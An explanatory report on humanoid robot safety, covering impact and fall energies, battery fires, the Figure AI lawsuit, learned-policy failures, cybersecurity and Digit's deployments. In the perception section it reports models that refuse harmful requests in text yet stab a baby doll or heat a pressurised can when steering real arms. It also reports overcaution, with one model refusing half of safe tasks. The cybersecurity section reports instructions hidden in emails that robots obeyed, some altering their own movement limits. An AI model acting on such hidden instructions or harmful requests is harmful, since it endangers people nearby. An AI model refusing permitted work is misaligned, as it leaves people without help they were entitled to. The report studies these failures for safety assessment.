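The model conservatively assumes that the body part absorbs all the energy of the collision. A real robot's padding and joints absorb some of it, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) points out.

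### Strikes and collisions

A humanoid can hit someone because its software selects the wrong movement, a joint controller malfunctions, or a person steps into the path of a correct movement. Slowing the arm is the most direct way to make injuries less severe, since halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

Lighter arms and compliant joints, which give way when pushed, reduce the robot's effective mass. Reducing it from 10 kg to 3 kg raises the speed limit for contact with the chest from 0.63 to 1.06 m/s. A soft cover acts as a second spring in line with the flesh. If the cover is as soft as the chest, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg can move at 0.89 m/s and hit with the same force as it would at 0.63 m/s without the cover.

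A humanoid that walks into someone can hit them with more mass than a fixed arm would, because its whole body is moving. For a fixed arm, the specification allows designers to count half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The 10 kg in the example therefore corresponds to an empty-handed arm with 20 kg of moving parts. If a 66 kg humanoid hit someone's chest as one rigid body, its speed limit would be about 0.35 m/s, a very slow walk. Its joints would give a little in practice, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

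The formula uses the relative speed of the two bodies, so a person who walks into a stationary humanoid at 1.6 m/s also exceeds the limit. Zanella and colleagues use a similar case, in which a person runs into a motionless robot, to ask what a robot could do to remain "safe". Padding can help in these collisions, but limiting the robot's speed can't because the robot is already still.

A fall after a collision may also do more harm than the collision itself. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes crash tests in which service robots and personal mobility devices ran into dummies. The tests predicted severe head injuries when the person fell to the ground after being hit. The researchers recommended absorbent materials and lower impact speeds. Limits on contact force don't address this danger, because a push too gentle to injure someone directly can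 still knock over a person who is unsteady.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American maker Figure AI concerns, in part, how hard a humanoid can hit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

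According to the complaint, as summarised in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel measured the impact force of the Figure 02 robot in July 2025 and found it to be twenty times the threshold of pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash 6 mm deep in its steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that the suit also accuses the company of abandoning certification of its emergency stop, removing a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its looks, and scaling back a safety plan it had shown to investors.

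Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, weeks after giving him a raise. He says the company's official reason was a change in business direction. A company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would prove his claims false in court. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a later CNBC article.

Even if Gruendel's figures are accurate, they are hard to translate into a risk of injury without knowing the arm's speed, the body region he had in mind and the stiffness of the target. At the same speed, an arm hits a hard target with much higher force than it hits flesh. The dented refrigerator is cruder evidence but easier to interpret, since a blow that gashes sheet steel could clearly injure a person. Figure 02 is no longer the company's current model. Its successor, introduced in October 2025,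 has soft materials and textiles on the outside.

### Trapped fingers and dropped loads

Fingers can get caught wherever two parts of a robot close on each other, such as behind a knee, inside an elbow or between an arm and the torso. This can happen when someone steadies a robot, plugs it in or clears a jam while a joint is moving. The limit for sustained force on a hand is 140 newtons. If a finger is 3 cm from the centre of a joint, the joint reaches that limit with a torque of only 4.2 newton-metres.

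An elbow can be that weak for some light tasks, but a knee has to support the robot's weight. A 66 kg robot standing with bent legs, its weight 15 cm behind its knees, needs roughly 50 newton-metres of torque in each knee, which would squeeze a trapped finger with about 1,600 N. Designers therefore have to cover the gap or shape it so that a finger still fits when the joint is fully bent. Cutting the power may not free the finger, because the leg could fold further as the robot collapses.

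A humanoid robot can injure someone by dropping a load if its hand loses its grip or power, or if the robot falls. A 10 kg crate that falls 1 m hits with about 98 joules of energy. Hands that stay closed without power, lower carrying heights, and rules that keep people out from under raised loads all reduce the risk. Protective shoes help warehouse workers, but few care-home residents wear them.

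### The energy of a fall

A walking robot can fall because it trips, slips, gets a shove or loses power. If a robot of 66 kg falls so that its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, gravity releases

E = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 520 J

This is about 330 times the chest limit. The amount that has built up when the robot reaches someone depends on how far it has tipped. The table assumes that the robot falls stiffly, like a plank, with its centre of mass starting at a height of 0.9 m.

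| Robot's position | Energy released | Multiple of the chest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning 10° | 9 J | 6 |
| Leaning 30° | 78 J | 50 |
| Leaning 60° | 290 J | 190 |
| On the floor | 520 J | 330 |

When a falling robot has tipped 30°, its head has moved about 0.8 m sideways and is still 1.4 m above the floor, where it could hit a standing adult in the chest or shoulder. By the time it reached a person lying on the floor, the robot would have gained almost the full 520 joules from its fall.

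Only part of this energy reaches the person. The robot's legs and hips usually hit the floor instead, taking their share of the energy with them. Some energy is also lost to friction in the joints as the robot folds, and to parts bending and cracking. If the person is standing, some goes into pushing them away rather than compressing their body.

The impact would exceed the chest limit, though, unless more than 99.7% of the energy went elsewhere. If a tenth of the energy reached the chest, the chest would receive 52 joules, 33 times the limit. The spring model would predict a force of 1,600 N and a chest compression of more than 6 cm, slightly deeper than the compressions used in resuscitation, which often break ribs. This is only a rough indication, because the limits correspond to a compression of about 1 cm and real chests don't behave like springs far beyond that.

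Low weight helps, but not enough to bring a fall within the limits. A 30 kg robot such as 1X's NEO would release about 235 joules over the same drop, and a tenth of that is still 15 times the chest limit. A thin cover would not make up the difference, because the padding and the chest together would have to compress by at least 19 cm to absorb 52 joules without exceeding 280 N.

To justify a lower performance level for fall prevention, makers of light robots have to show that a fall would cause no permanent injury. This is less demanding than meeting the pain limits, which they don't necessarily have to do. But those limits can't be used to determine whether a fall would cause permanent injury, because they don't indicate where serious injury begins.

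The limits are poorly suited to falls in other ways too. The speed formula assumes the body part can move away after impact, which is impossible for someone lying on the floor. It also leaves out the robot's weight, which keeps pressing on anyone trapped underneath. The limit for lasting force on the chest is 140 N, the weight of about 14 kg, so an average humanoid would exceed it by resting less than a quarter of its weight there.

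A humanoid robot that falls on someone can hit their head, where a blow is most likely to kill. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft document on contact limits for machines in general, covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it gives no limits for the head.

### What researchers have measured

The most detailed recent measurements come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*. The team, from the National University of Singapore, ETH Zürich and the robot maker EngineAI, covered a 42 kg PM01 humanoid with a material that is soft to the touch but stiffens in less than a millisecond under impact. They first simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power loss, obstacles and slips. The hardest impacts were mostly on the sides of the body and on joints that stick out, so the team put the thickest padding there.

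They then pushed the robot over, tripped it and cut its power. Pressure-sensitive film on the robot, the floor and a punching bag recorded the highest pressure at each point.

| Test | Without cover | With cover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg weight dropped 1 m onto a sample, peak force | 86.8 kN | 11.2 kN (12 mm layer) |
| Whole-body falls | severe damage after one or two | no visible damage after more than 30 |
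| Robot's surface, median pressure | 19.5 MPa | 11.3 MPa |
| Floor under the falling torso, highest pressure | 122.8 MPa | 71.6 MPa |
| Punching bag hit by the arm, highest pressure | 19.4 MPa | 8.0 MPa |

The cover clearly protects the robot, but its benefit to people is less certain because the team didn't use a crash-test dummy. The floor results don't apply directly to a person, since a body is much softer than a floor and spreads the load differently.

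The punching bag is a closer substitute. The pressure exceeded 2.5 MPa over 3.7 cm² of the bag without the cover and over 1.0 cm² with it. If the whole of each area reached that pressure at the same moment, the force was at least 925 N without the cover and 250 N with it. The 250 N figure is just below the 280 N pain limit for the chest, but it leaves out the rest of the contact area, where the pressure was too low for the film to register. The cover may therefore reduce the force from well above the pain limit to near it, at the one arm speed the team tested.

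Wang and colleagues also used recordings of people falling safely to train a neural network to turn the robot as it fell, so that padded areas such as the knees landed first. The training rewarded low impacts on the robot's joints but did not teach the robot to avoid bystanders. A robot that lands on its knees to protect its hips could drive a knee into someone on the floor. To protect people, the network would also need data on where they are and enough time to steer the fall away from them.

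*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. The trends it identifies are ways to avoid collisions, soften contact and cope with faults and falls, not measurements of injury. Engineers already have a method for measuring injury, as the dummy tests on other service robots show.

### Battery fire

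Fire is the only danger that can reach people far from the robot. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery stores about 3 million joules when full, thousands of times the energy of a fall. It normally releases this energy over hours. But if a lithium-ion cell is crushed, pierced, overcharged or faulty, it can heat up until its contents react and produce still more heat. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The cell gives off flammable, toxic gas, and the reaction can spread to nearby cells.

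A fall could start a fire by damaging the battery, which many humanoids carry in the torso. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one or two falls cracked the unpadded robot's housing and damaged its circuit boards. A strong battery case, barriers between cells, and electronics that stop charging at unsafe temperatures or voltages reduce the risk. Staff can also keep a robot out of use after a hard fall until someone has inspected its battery, and charge robots away from bedrooms and escape routes.

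Makers' assurances about batteries are no substitute for test results. In June 2025, two months before his dismissal, Gruendel himself wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had designed what it believed was the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market. A buyer would need test results showing what happens to the rest of the pack when one cell catches fire, and whether the pack survives repeated falls.

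## How do the robot's learned perception and decisions fail?

A humanoid can hurt someone if its software misjudges the situation, even when its motors, sensors and battery work as designed. Learned models are especially prone to this because they pick up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and nobody can list in advance every situation where those patterns will produce the wrong action.

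Most of the evidence comes from simulations and table-mounted robot arms. It still matters for humanoids, because many of them use the same kinds of model to control their arms.

### Fetching a cup of tea

Suppose a care-home resident asks a robot to bring her a cup of tea. The robot has to go to the kitchen, pick up the right cup, carry it back and hand it over. Each layer of its software can fail in a different way.

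The robot might fail to detect a person. A network trained mostly on pictures of standing adults may miss someone lying on the floor or sitting under a blanket. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which social robots' person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people.

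In the kitchen, the robot might mistake a bottle of cleaner for a bottle of milk. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often took a firm, collision-free grip on an object that merely resembled the right one. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models that used camera images to steer a pair of real robot arms. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, never recognised a baby doll on the table as a doll.

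The robot might also misread the instruction. In simulated tests described in *Leap-VLA* (2026), when researchers changed the task in the instruction, the model typically went back to the task it had trained on. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model reached for the cookies when a reworded instruction called its target a "dark-colored dish".

Even if the robot gets all this right, it can make a correct movement in the wrong context. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Our robot might smoothly hand the tea to a resident who has just fallen asleep.

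Some errors do harm because the robot doesn't notice them. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had models stack thin-walled bowls. The gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The stronger models did this, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper and tried again to grasp bowls they were already holding. A robot that doesn't notice it has spilled tea in a corridor might leave the puddle for someone to slip on.

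Finally, the robot's map or memory may be out of date. For example, the robot may return to the right armchair after someone else has sat down in it. Models also tend to check for danger only once, at the start. In the trials by Sun, Leet and colleagues, only 12 of 214 refusals on safety grounds came after the robot had begun its task, and in 11 of those 12, the sign of danger was already visible in the first image.

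### Why new surroundings cause mistakes

Training adjusts a learned policy's internal numbers until its movements match those in the training examples. That match is little guide to what the policy will do when a scene looks different from all of them. The policy still produces a movement, and often nothing in its output shows that the movement is unreliable. It may also have learned to rely on a coincidence in those examples, such as the cup always standing to the left of the kettle.

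Researchers measure this weakness by changing one thing at a time. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which good models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, such as its camera mounting and the table height. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives one model's results on LIBERO's original tasks and on more than 10,000 altered versions of them. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) includes GR00T N1.7, from a family of models Nvidia developed for humanoids.

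| Simulated test | What changed | Success rate as the change grew |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-RIG*, nine models | hardware and set-up | 93% → 77% → 51% |
| *RoboSeed*, one model | objects, wording and surroundings | 97% → 80% |
| *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T N1.7 | camera position | 63% → 46% → 29% |
| *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T N1.7 | typing errors in the instruction | 61% → 56% → 43% |
| *LIBERO-Safety*, best of eight models | position, then orientation, of the object to grasp | 79% → 59% → 35% |

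Extra objects on the table did not reduce GR00T's success, and brighter or darker images made little difference. Because some changes cause many more failures than others, a buyer can't predict from one kind of change how a robot will cope with another. The camera results matter particularly for humanoids, since a fall could knock a camera out of position.

More training data reduces collisions, but slowly. In *LIBERO-Safety*, the best model had to work around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. It collided in 12.7% of trials when trained on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 10.0% when trained on 500. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything in the scene never collided, which shows that a safe path usually existed, but a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have that information.

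### Why long tasks fail

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. Fetching tea can take 50 steps, counting every door, turn and grasp. A robot that gets 99% of steps right would complete all 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
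|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, the robot could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

Real robots can do better than the formula predicts if they detect their mistakes. If the 99% robot detects nine out of ten errors and retries each of those once, its success rate rises to about 99.9% per step and 95% for the whole task. Robots can also do worse, because a mistake often puts them in a situation their training examples didn't cover, which makes the next mistake more likely. The 99% robot would spend an average of 11 of the 50 steps off course if it never recovered from its first error, compared with half a step if it recovered from every error at once.

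Leet and colleagues tested nine general AI models on six tasks with two real robot arms, giving each model up to 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, mostly by completing part of a task. They usually chose the right next step and recovered from failed grasps. They often failed because of a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or bumping a safe shut before everything was inside.

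*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 2,100 times on 42 simulated tasks. The model's average success rate was only 22%, but this was higher than that of all 40 publicly listed robot policies. It succeeded in 8% of attempts at long tasks and 4% of attempts at pouring liquid into a cup, where the best specialised policy reached 42%. The team also tried the model on real robot arms, but its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

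These figures are improving fast. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score on their tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a better interface between GPT-6 Astra and the simulated robot raised success at sorting objects from 56% to 98%, and at stacking blocks from 86% to 100%. Success at picking items from a moving conveyor rose from 4% to 34%, which is still far too low for a warehouse.

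### Recognising danger and acting on it

A robot that completes more tasks is safer only if it also declines the dangerous ones. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) and *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about risky situations, without using a robot. Three other studies let the models act. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated arm, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used both simulated and real arms, and *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used mainly simulation.

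| Test | Setting | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | text, images and video | 770 scenarios; GPT, Claude and Gemini models | top models identified 92% of risks in text, but every model broke stated physical limits in over 30% of cases |
| Cui, Zhao and colleagues | generated images and video | 1,632 tasks, 16 models | best model fully correct in 56% of single images and 62% of sequences |
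| Chang and colleagues | simulated arm | 91 dangerous and 12 safe scenes; 12 general models, 8 vision-language-action models | general models caused harm in 37% of dangerous runs and refused in 27% |
| Chen and colleagues | simulated and real arms | 51 tasks, 4 vision-language-action models; one model on five kinds of task on the real arm | real arm completed 46% of safe tasks and 40% of dangerous ones |
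| Sun, Leet and colleagues | simulated and real arms | 5 tasks, 7 models; 864 real trials with 6 of them | refusals fell from 72% in text to 18% when models steered the real grippers |
| Sun and Zhang | simulated arm, plus five real trials | 36 tasks, 3 models | harmless-sounding requests ended unsafely in 71% to 100% of cases, with no refusals |

The models' main weakness is failing to act on dangers they can identify when asked. When Chang and colleagues asked whether a task was risky, ten of the 12 general models identified more than 87% of the dangerous ones. When the same models controlled the arm, only two refused more than 70% of the time. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%.

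Sun, Leet and colleagues found the same gap on real robot arms. They asked models to put a can on a burner, without mentioning that it held compressed air. The models complied in 174 runs, and none of their notes mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

For care work, the most worrying results from Chang and colleagues concern poisoning. When asked to put closed bottles of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten, models did so in 61% of runs and refused in only 7%. The movement itself, placing a bottle on a table, looks harmless. Models may be even weaker on tasks that need specialised knowledge. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes a test in which general models' safety performance fell by an average of 32% in high-risk laboratory work, such as handling chemicals.

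Vision-language-action models can look safer than they are because they fail at so many tasks. After Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless versions of the tasks, it caused harm in 35% of dangerous runs, up from 19%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, a model trained only on safe tasks likewise handed dangerous objects to a baby mannequin in 82% of trials, compared with 89% for harmless objects.

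Training can correct much of this. When Chen and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training data, dangerous completions on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss of success on safe tasks. However, this result covers only five kinds of task. In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred when the safe and dangerous versions looked almost the same. A different method in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) achieved a smaller gain, raising π0.5's rate of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

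Models can also be too cautious. In *EmbodiSafety*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused 49% of the single-image tasks it could have carried out safely. A care robot that refused to fetch a glass of water half the time would be of little use, and staff would look for ways around its refusals.

These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous scenes. Small differences in set-up also change the results greatly. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused 57% of dangerous tasks in Chang and colleagues' test and none in Sun and Zhang's.

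### Harmful and discriminatory requests

Some researchers have asked robots to do things that are plainly wrong. Sun, Leet and colleagues told models to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time in text, but never when it controlled real robot arms. In three attempts with the arms, it correctly identified the doll and stabbed it. A chatbot's refusals in text are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls robot arms. GPT-6 Astra also drew a Nazi flag with a real arm when Sun and Zhang told it to.

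Barez describes experiments in which robots rejected blunt commands such as "hit that person" but accepted disguised ones. In one experiment, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for a bomb.

Azeem and colleagues tested language models for discrimination by asking them the kinds of questions a robot might have to answer. GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners. Mistral 7B chose a sad face for a robot greeting an old person. Some models also accepted a request to take away someone's mobility aid, which could leave a care-home resident stranded. The models are now several years old and the team tested them only in text, so the results show what to test for in a care robot but not how today's models would perform.

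### When nothing is broken

Most of these failures involve no broken part, so PFHD, which covers only breakdowns, doesn't count them. A maker also can't measure a neural network's error rate once and treat it as fixed, because it depends on what the robot encounters. The same person detector might miss very few people in a bright warehouse where everyone wears a reflective vest, and far more in a care home at night.

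Duplicating the network doesn't solve the problem either. If two independent relays each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together only once in a million. But two copies of a network make the same mistake when given the same image, so the second adds no protection. Azeem and colleagues cite the safety researcher Khlaaf, who argues that methods for random hardware failures don't suit complex AI systems and proposes assessing the whole system within its operational design domain, the specific conditions in which it will work.

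Carmakers call this kind of safety "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers it. A vehicle has SOTIF if its design limits and foreseeable misuse pose no unreasonable risk when every part works. A camera that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky lacks SOTIF, even if its electronics are reliable.

The standard distinguishes between hazardous situations that engineers know about and those they haven't discovered yet. For the tea robot, glare from a kitchen window might be a known hazard. The maker could add a sensor that sunlight doesn't affect, or keep the robot out of the kitchen at certain hours. An undiscovered hazard might be a clear glass of hot water that the robot mistakes for an empty one. Engineers search for such cases through analysis and testing until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative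 safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this work starts with the specification and continues after the product is in use, because the standard requires field monitoring.

### Takeover by outsiders

An attacker who breaks into a humanoid's software could deliberately make it misbehave. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other commercial robots are less secure. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the G1's connections can carry commands and software updates to the robot as well as data from it.

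Security varies widely between makers, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of legged robots. One reported weakness affected two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems users had reported and would send out updates. Owners then have to make sure every robot receives them.

The same access that lets an intruder steal or destroy data on an office computer could let them move a humanoid's arm, raise its speed limit, or shut down its balance controller and drop it on someone. An intruder can also choose the worst moment and attack many robots at once, so failure rates don't help estimate this risk either.

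Robots that use language models may also fail by obeying instructions hidden in material they read. Sun and Zhang planted such instructions in emails and other files, and the models carried them out in 82% to 91% of cases. In some cases, this changed the robot's own movement limits.

The best protection is to put safety functions on a separate controller that nobody can alter over the network. On a walking robot, the maker also has to protect the balance software, because a safe stop depends on it.

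### What a simple safety layer can and cannot do

Many engineers accept that the AI will make mistakes and want a simpler system that can overrule it. Barez calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and an emergency brake that works even if the AI fails. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) argues for combining AI perception with a small, predictable safety core. Sharif has a commercial interest in this idea as a co-founder of 3Laws, a robot-safety company, but it is sound engineering. Leet and colleagues used a basic version in their experiments. One check kept the arms within their operating limits, and another capped how far the arms could move in a single action.

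A low enough speed cap keeps a blow from the robot's arm below the pain limit, no matter how badly the AI misreads the scene.

Keeping a distance is harder, because the safety layer has to detect people. A laser scanner can do this without recognising what it detects, but many scan only one horizontal plane and could miss an outstretched hand. If the layer relies on AI to detect people, as it does in Agility's Digit 5, it can make the same kinds of mistake as the system it is meant to check. A strict distance limit would also stop the robot from handing over the tea.

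Other hazards have little to do with the robot's speed or its distance from people. A robot can harm a resident by delivering scalding tea or another resident's tablets, even if it moves slowly and gently and touches no one.

| What goes wrong | What a simple layer can do |
|---|---|
| The arm swings towards someone's face | Limit its speed and force |
| The robot walks towards a person the AI missed | Stop it, if a separate sensor detects the person |
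| The cup tips on the way | Limit tilt and acceleration, but not prevent every spill |
| The tea is too hot | Nothing, without a temperature sensor |
| The robot brings the wrong medicine | Nothing, without a separate check of the medicine and the person |
| The robot leaves cleaner beside food | Nothing, because the movement is normal |

A second AI model could check the meaning of a task. Chen and colleagues tested one in simulation that could block the robot's actions. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but only 73% of chemical hazards and none of the cases where the robot would have damaged or lost someone's belongings. It also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Such a check is worth having, especially since models recognise danger better when they do nothing else. But the second model may miss the same hazards as the model it supervises, and its error rate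 is far too high for a safety function.

A more dependable solution is to change the task so that simple devices can check it. The kitchen could serve tea at a safe temperature in cups with lids. A locked dispenser could release tablets only after scanning the resident's wristband. These measures work well for a few tasks, but each new task needs its own, and makers sell humanoids on the promise that they will keep taking on more tasks.

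## What does use in warehouses and factories show so far?

A robot's task is much easier to keep simple in a warehouse than in a kitchen. The bins are all alike, the floor is flat, and trained staff can stay out of a marked area. Agility's Digit has worked in these conditions since late 2023, always behind barriers. The records of Digit and a few competitors show that a humanoid can repeat one job for months, but they are weak evidence of safety near people because the barriers kept people away.

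### How Agility made Digit safer

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* is the company's own account of Digit's safety system. Around the time of the first trials at Amazon in 2023, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, so someone had to notice a problem and press the button.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This was an improvement, but it also created a new hazard, because Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller.

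In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced the next version of Digit, with an onboard safety controller that can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop (a controlled halt, then power off), which works even if Digit has lost its connection. Staff at the site received a control pendant so they could intervene.

Digit's onboard controller supports safety functions up to PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). A safety function can be no more dependable than its weakest part, so no function that relies on this controller can reach PL e. The controller's rating is therefore enough for work behind barriers, but not for preventing falls in a busy aisle, which requires PL e. The rating also doesn't cover the balance software.

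Agility concluded that these measures were not enough to protect people nearby, and kept every deployed Digit in a work cell. In November 2025, a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, inspected Digit at an e-commerce customer's site and passed it. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) calls this a first for a humanoid. Such an inspection applies to equipment as installed at one site, so it is weak evidence that the same robot would be safe on an open floor.

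The barriers take up a lot of room. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody could put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

### The operating record

By September 2026, Agility's Digit robots had worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Two months later, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gave the same number of hours, so the figure is probably a rounded minimum rather than a running count.

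The nine sites differ greatly in how much work the robots do. In mid-2026, New Market Pitch, a market-research site, could confirm steady daily work at only two. At one, a GXO warehouse in Georgia, Digit lifts plastic bins off wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors. At the other, a South Carolina factory owned by the bearing maker Schaeffler, Digit moves 25-pound baskets of parts from a stamping press to a washing machine. According to IIoT World, it works two four-hour shifts a day there, with a break to recharge.

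Agility has never published the size of its fleet. New Market Pitch's best guess is 75 robots, within a range of 40 to 150. If 75 robots had shared the 65,000 hours equally, each would have worked fewer than 900. Agility's sales also suggest a small fleet. The company plans to rent out its next model for about $102,000 a year, and its 2025 revenue of $1.8 million would equal a year's rent on about 18 robots at that price.

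Makers and customers have published a few figures on speed and success, which the table compares. The Figure 02 results come from Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The figures for the HMND 01 Alpha, made by the British company Humanoid, come from Siemens, which tried the robot in its own logistics operations. The blog Live in the Future describes a livestream in which three Figure 03 robots sorted packages in May 2026.

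| Robot | Setting | Published result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | GXO warehouse | over 100,000 totes in about 16 months | depends on hours worked |
| Digit | trade show, 2025 | 98% to 100% of cycles successful | 66 totes an hour |
| Figure 02 | BMW car plant, two robots | over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | about 72 parts an hour |
| Figure 03 | livestream, three robots | nearly 250,000 packages in just over eight days | about 1,250 packages an hour in total |
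| HMND 01 Alpha | Siemens logistics | over 90% of attempts successful, for more than eight hours | 60 totes an hour |

New Market Pitch estimates that Digit moved only 13 to 20 totes an hour at GXO, roughly a quarter of its speed at the trade show. That estimate is shaky because it implies that Digit worked between 15 and 23 hours every weekday. At eight hours a day, the rate would be about 37 totes an hour. Automation World reported in July 2025 that Digit had moved more than 300,000 "orders" at GXO, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 totes.

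The Figure 02 pilot at BMW lasted 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The pilot's 1,250 hours equal only 125 such shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot, so the two robots can't have worked full shifts throughout. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that the company is moving on to the Figure 03 for sorting parts.

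Even robots with high success rates need a lot of human help. A robot that moves 66 totes an hour with a 98% success rate fails about ten times in an eight-hour shift. At 60 totes an hour and a 90% success rate, it would fail 48 times. It may recover from many of these failures by trying again, but a person has to help with the rest, which may mean entering the robot's work cell.

How often people have to help a robot is one of the most useful safety figures a maker could publish. BMW's pilot was judged on interventions, cycle time and placement accuracy, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The totals for hours and parts don't show how often people had to help. The Figure 03 livestream ended without hardware failures or emergency interventions, according to Live in the Future, but a robot can drop or misplace packages without any hardware failing.

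New Market Pitch found no public figures for Digit's uptime or for its average time between failures or incidents. It also reports that an Agility contractor supervises the robot at Schaeffler. The best public figure for falls comes from Agility, which said after a 2023 trade show that Digit had fallen a couple of times in about 20 hours of demonstrations. Digit's hardware and software have changed a great deal since then, so that rate may be far too high for today's robot, but no newer figure is public.

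In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Agility's chairman said that safety "often lags behind technical ability" and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). He also described Digit as working "alongside human coworkers", although every deployed Digit was behind a barrier at the time.

### How Digit 5 is meant to share space

Digit 5, the model meant to work without barriers, is 1.81 m tall and can lift 22.7 kg. It weighs 129 kg, almost twice as much as the average humanoid, and a fall in which its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m would release about 1,000 joules. Keeping people out of its way is therefore especially important.

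Digit 5's cameras and other sensors feed an AI system that looks for people. The system runs on an onboard computer, IGX Thor, which NVIDIA sells as part of a safety platform for robots. When the system detects someone, Digit 5 can move out of the way, stop or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

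Sitting down signals that the robot is harmless and lets it switch off its motors without falling far. Sitting could therefore serve as Digit 5's minimum risk condition, though the robot may be holding a heavy load when someone appears.

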